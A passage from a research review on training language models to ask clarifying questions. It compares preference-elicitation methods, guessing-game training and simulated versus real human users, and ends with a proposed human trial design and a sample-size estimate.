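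*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for ideal answers. It starts from a complete profile of someone's taste in films, written by a language model from that person's ratings in the MovieLens database. One profile lists favorite genres, types of humor and directors such as Steven Spielberg, and notes limited interest in animated musicals.

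A larger model, Gemini 2.0, orders these facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The program then removes the facts one by one, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. In the example, it removes the remark about animated musicals first, then the directors. Each step produces a training example in which the questioner is given what is left of the profile and learns to ask for the fact that was just removed. In reverse order, the examples form a conversation that starts with a general question, such as one about genres, and becomes more specific.

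This is ordinary imitation and needs no reinforcement learning, so it is relatively simple to run. Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and report that it became significantly better at finding out preferences, which they measured by comparing the real profile with the one the questioner pieced together. Including the earlier questions as well as the answers in the partial profile helped the model avoid repeating itself.

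However, the researchers chose the rule that orders the questions, and the model gets no reward for asking first about whatever matters most to the recommendation. With this method, a traveller's inability to fly on Sundays would probably come up late in the conversation, because it is a very specific fact. The researchers also trained their simulated user on the same kind of data as the questioner, which improved the results significantly, so some of the success may come from how well the two models match.

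Direct training weakens the argument that games make training data easy to produce, because a language model can write a thousand personas about as easily as a thousand secret words. Games still have the advantage that a program can check whether the final guess is correct. In the preference methods, a language model writes the ideal answer or the profile, and the questioner also learns that model's mistakes.

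None of these studies directly compares the two approaches by training one copy of a model on games and another on simulated preferences, then testing both on the same users. The published percentages can't replace such a comparison because the studies used different measures, starting models and simulated users. Auzina and colleagues report up to 15% on requests derived from STaR-GATE, based on grades on a scale of 1 to 10. Dou and Liu report 9.32% on similar tasks, based on GPT-4's choices between answers.

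The closest thing to a comparison comes from Qian and colleagues. Their best training scheme raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on travel preferences, a task it had practised, from 0.141 to 0.509 on 471 test cases, but barely changed its score on the intent task, which was held out of training. Part of the travel gain probably came from learning the interface, and the intent task had less room for improvement because the untrained model already did well. Still, the results suggest that a developer who can simulate the requests that matter should include them in the training and use games as a supplement.

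## Simulated answerers compared with real people

Most of the users in the experiments so far were language models, which answer every question and stay until the end. A real traveller may mention a four-year-old child before the assistant asks, take a question about the budget to mean the budget per night, reply "just pick something" to the third question, or close the window. A questioner that has practised only with models has rarely had to handle such behaviour.

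Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because the simulated user's replies determine which conversations the questioner learns from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that a model told to play a user tends to reply predictably, so training covers only a narrow range of situations. A person's first unexpected reply takes the questioner outside that range. Its next question is then likely to be worse, which makes another unexpected reply more likely, and the errors can build up over the conversation.

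Researchers saw a gap between simulated and real partners before they had large language models. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked people to identify a secret picture by questioning a program that could see it. One version of the program had learned from recorded conversations, and another had also practised with a machine questioner. The practice had improved results with machine partners, but people did no better with the practised version. The study is only a loose precedent for training a questioner, because the person asked the questions.

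Suh and colleagues build on a more encouraging 2019 experiment with the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which a program that practised with an imitation of human players later worked well with real people. The success of such training may therefore depend largely on how closely the practice partner resembles a person.

### Human players of a guessing game

Qian and colleagues tested their best trained models with human answerers in two games, entity guessing and turtle soup. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, where GPT-4o answered.

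| Game and model | GPT-4o answers | People answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity guessing, 4B | 0.610 (25 of 41) | 0.780 (32 of 41) |
| Entity guessing, 8B | 0.561 (23 of 41) | 0.780 (32 of 41) |
| Turtle soup, 4B | 0.184 | 0.295 |

The models did better with human answerers than with GPT-4o, mainly because the humans gave extra clues. GPT-4o could only reply "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the human players treated the task as a cooperative game. One told the model that an event had happened "in the past, but not that far". Hints like this stay just within the researchers' rule against revealing the answer.

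The players also judged the final guesses, which may have raised the scores a little. GPT-4o is instructed to reject close but wrong guesses, and a friendly person might be more generous. With 41 secrets, the increases are about 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors, so people probably made the game easier, but it is hard to tell by how much.

Real players made the game harder than simulated ones did in Hu and colleagues' 2018 celebrity guessing games, where some people gave wrong answers about the secret. People can evidently make a guessing game easier or harder, depending on what they know and how much they can say.

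According to the appendix, the human players in Qian and colleagues' test were five PhD students in computer science, who volunteered without pay and split the tasks among themselves. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it is weak evidence about users with a task of their own. The students knew the secret exactly, whereas someone booking a trip may not know what would suit them. The students also wanted the model to win, and their only job was to answer its questions, while for a traveller each question delays the booking.

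The test also can't show that training helped, because the students played only with trained models. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model might have improved just as much with the same hints.

### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of user affects a test result. They used the same assistant throughout, a GPT-5.5 agent handling customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench, and changed only who played the customer.

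| Customer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.6% |

A developer who tested this agent with a leading model as the customer would see it fail about one task in six, but with people it failed more than one in three. The agent failed more often with the small Qwen models than with people, so using a weaker model does not solve the problem. Simulators trained specifically to imitate users came closer, with the agent's success rates at most 10.3 percentage points from its rate with people.

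The real people were also following scripts. One script describes a private person, reluctant to share information, who wants to exchange a desk lamp on order for the cheapest one available. The human participant playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then supplied both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details without hesitation. A real customer, with their own lamp and privacy at stake, might have behaved differently from all three.

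Phan and colleagues' own simulator, also called MIMESIS, comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the human's next message in 21.2 million examples from existing conversations.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, from 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they wrote what they did and how they felt about the replies.
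3. Reinforcement learning on 24 tasks rewarded it for behaving like a person. One of these tasks covered 13 difficult habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through.

GPT-5.6 identified the 13 habits in the annotated conversations. The most common, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, which a good questioner should be able to prevent. Declining to answer a clarifying question, or answering only part of it, was third with 78 instances.

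When Phan and colleagues grouped the customer-service tasks by difficulty, success rates with the larger version of MIMESIS differed from those with people by about 7 points on average, compared with 19 for GPT-5.5. In a separate test, however, a judge model could tell MIMESIS conversations from human ones about 89% of the time. The larger version can also exaggerate, as in the desk-lamp task, where it refused to identify itself at all and eventually asked for a transfer.

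### Training agents against a more realistic user

Phan and colleagues then trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, on the five UserRL training tasks, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS simulating the user. They tested it on all eight UserRL tasks with nine simulated users it had not trained with. The mean score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS, and the assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users.

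The appendix gives results for each task. The table averages them over the nine users and puts the intent score on the scale used earlier, where asking about a very important missing detail earns 1 point. The last column shows results with a form of coaching added. After each reply, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a note on how the assistant could have done better. Training then strengthens the parts of the reply that would have been more probable if the assistant had seen the note.

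| Task | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity guessing (held out) | 39.0% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| Intent (held out) | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.93 | 1.85 |
| Travel (trained) | 6.4% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Guessing scores rose by about the same amount whether the assistant trained with GPT-5.5 or with MIMESIS, the more realistic user, probably because an answerer limited to "yes", "no" or "maybe" has little room to behave like a person. The choice of user made a clear difference on the intent task, where training with GPT-5.5 left the assistant slightly worse than before and training with MIMESIS improved it. A developer who tracked only the guessing score could easily miss this.

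Of the three tasks, only travel planning ends in a recommendation, and its results were nearly the same with both simulators. The scores are far lower than in Qian and colleagues' own experiments, so only the differences between columns are informative.

The overall gain of 3.4 points also calls for caution. The figures match an average weighted by the number of test cases in each task. With those weights, about a third of the gain comes from the intent task and another third from a task where the assistant works out a hidden rule for numbers. In UserRL, a program gives the replies in the number task, so a more realistic user could not have helped there directly. Part of the gain may therefore reflect chance differences between training runs. Testing with nine users does not rule this out, because they all faced the same two trained assistants.

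All nine simulated users were also language models. Four were simulators that other researchers had built, and five were general-purpose models. The result therefore shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulated users, but not whether real people would notice any improvement.

### Assistants tested with 283 people

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same method and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to play a person. The other was the same model after further training on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Each simulated conversation lasted at most five turns, and two judge models scored the assistant's helpfulness.

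Each of the 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
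| Trained with imitation of real users vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Imitation of real users vs role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player brought no detectable benefit, although the interval includes a small one. This was so even though the role-player was instructed to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and let the assistant ask for clarification. Asking a model to act like a difficult user therefore seems to be a poor substitute for learning from real users.

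More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. Starting with a real user's first message and giving the role-player varied personalities, such as an impatient one, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55% to 61%. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users reached 68%. Replacing the role-player with a larger, newer model had no clear effect, but using a larger model to imitate real users produced a better assistant.

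The most useful result for judging other studies comes from pairing each assistant with several simulated users. These are the judges' scores out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitation of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second imitation, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

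The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player and 12 with the two imitations, which it had not trained with. People saw no improvement. Suh and colleagues suggest testing across simulators as a practical stand-in for testing with people. Such testing identified the better assistant here, but it greatly overstated the benefit of the weaker one. Gains with unfamiliar simulated users, such as those Phan and colleagues report, could therefore shrink or disappear with people. The comparison is rough because the judges gave scores while the participants chose between replies, and because their writing tasks differed.

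The study is limited as evidence about guessing games because none of its assistants trained on games and the participants judged each reply as a whole. An assistant could therefore win by writing better prose rather than by asking better questions, and some participants did praise longer or better-organized drafts. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics or coding requests, which usually have a right answer, and the largest gap was in creative writing. Guessing games also have a right answer, so a simple simulated answerer may be good enough for the game itself, but the questioner then gets no practice with the people it will meet afterwards.

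### Designing a trial of game training with people

A trial of game training would need a different set-up, in which each participant talks to only one assistant from start to finish. When two assistants share a conversation, each benefits from the answers to the other's questions. Participants should also have a request of their own rather than a script. Choosing a book would work well. Participants describe what they feel like reading, and the assistant picks from a catalogue of 500 books. One participant in ten receives the recommended book, so everyone has a reason to answer carefully.

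The trial assigns people at random to three versions of the same model:

- **Control:** the original model, with a little training on the format and an instruction to ask useful questions.
- **Game:** the control model after reinforcement learning on guessing games only.
- **Preferences:** the control model after the same amount of reinforcement learning on simulated readers.

Each assistant may ask up to eight questions and can recommend a book at any point. Participants can write as much as they like, skip a question or leave. Training three copies each of the game and preference models, and dividing the participants among them, would keep one lucky training run from deciding the result.

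After the conversation, and before learning what the assistant recommended, participants see 20 books in random order and choose the five they would most like to read. The assistant succeeds if its recommendation is among the five, which would happen 25% of the time with a random book. The list also includes two books for comparison. The model chooses one from the opening request alone, to measure how much the questions added. A separate model, the same for all three groups, chooses the other after reading the finished conversation, to measure how much the assistants found out.

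Conversations that people leave early count as failures, because excluding them would favor an assistant that drives impatient people away. The trial should also record the number of questions, the time taken, the questions skipped and how tiresome people found the conversation. Researchers could message participants a week later to ask whether they would still choose the same book.

For the sample size, suppose the control succeeds with 50% of people and the game-trained model with 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

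n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385. Other assumptions change the number a great deal:

| Success rate, control → game | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 55% | about 1,560 | about 4,690 |
| 50% → 60% | 385 | 1,155 |
| 50% → 65% | 167 | 501 |
| 50% → 70% | 91 | 273 |

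Assuming an improvement of 10 points is optimistic, given how little of the simulated gain carried over to real people in Suh and colleagues' study. If the true improvement were 5 points, a trial with 385 people per group would have only about a 28% chance of detecting it. The developer should therefore name the comparison between the game and control groups as the main one before the trial starts, and report the confidence interval for the difference.

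Paying 1,155 participants $12 an hour for 15-minute sessions would cost about $3,500, and the books, at $20 each, would add roughly $2,300. The total, before platform fees and the cost of running the models, would be less than a third of what Tajwar and colleagues spent on model calls.
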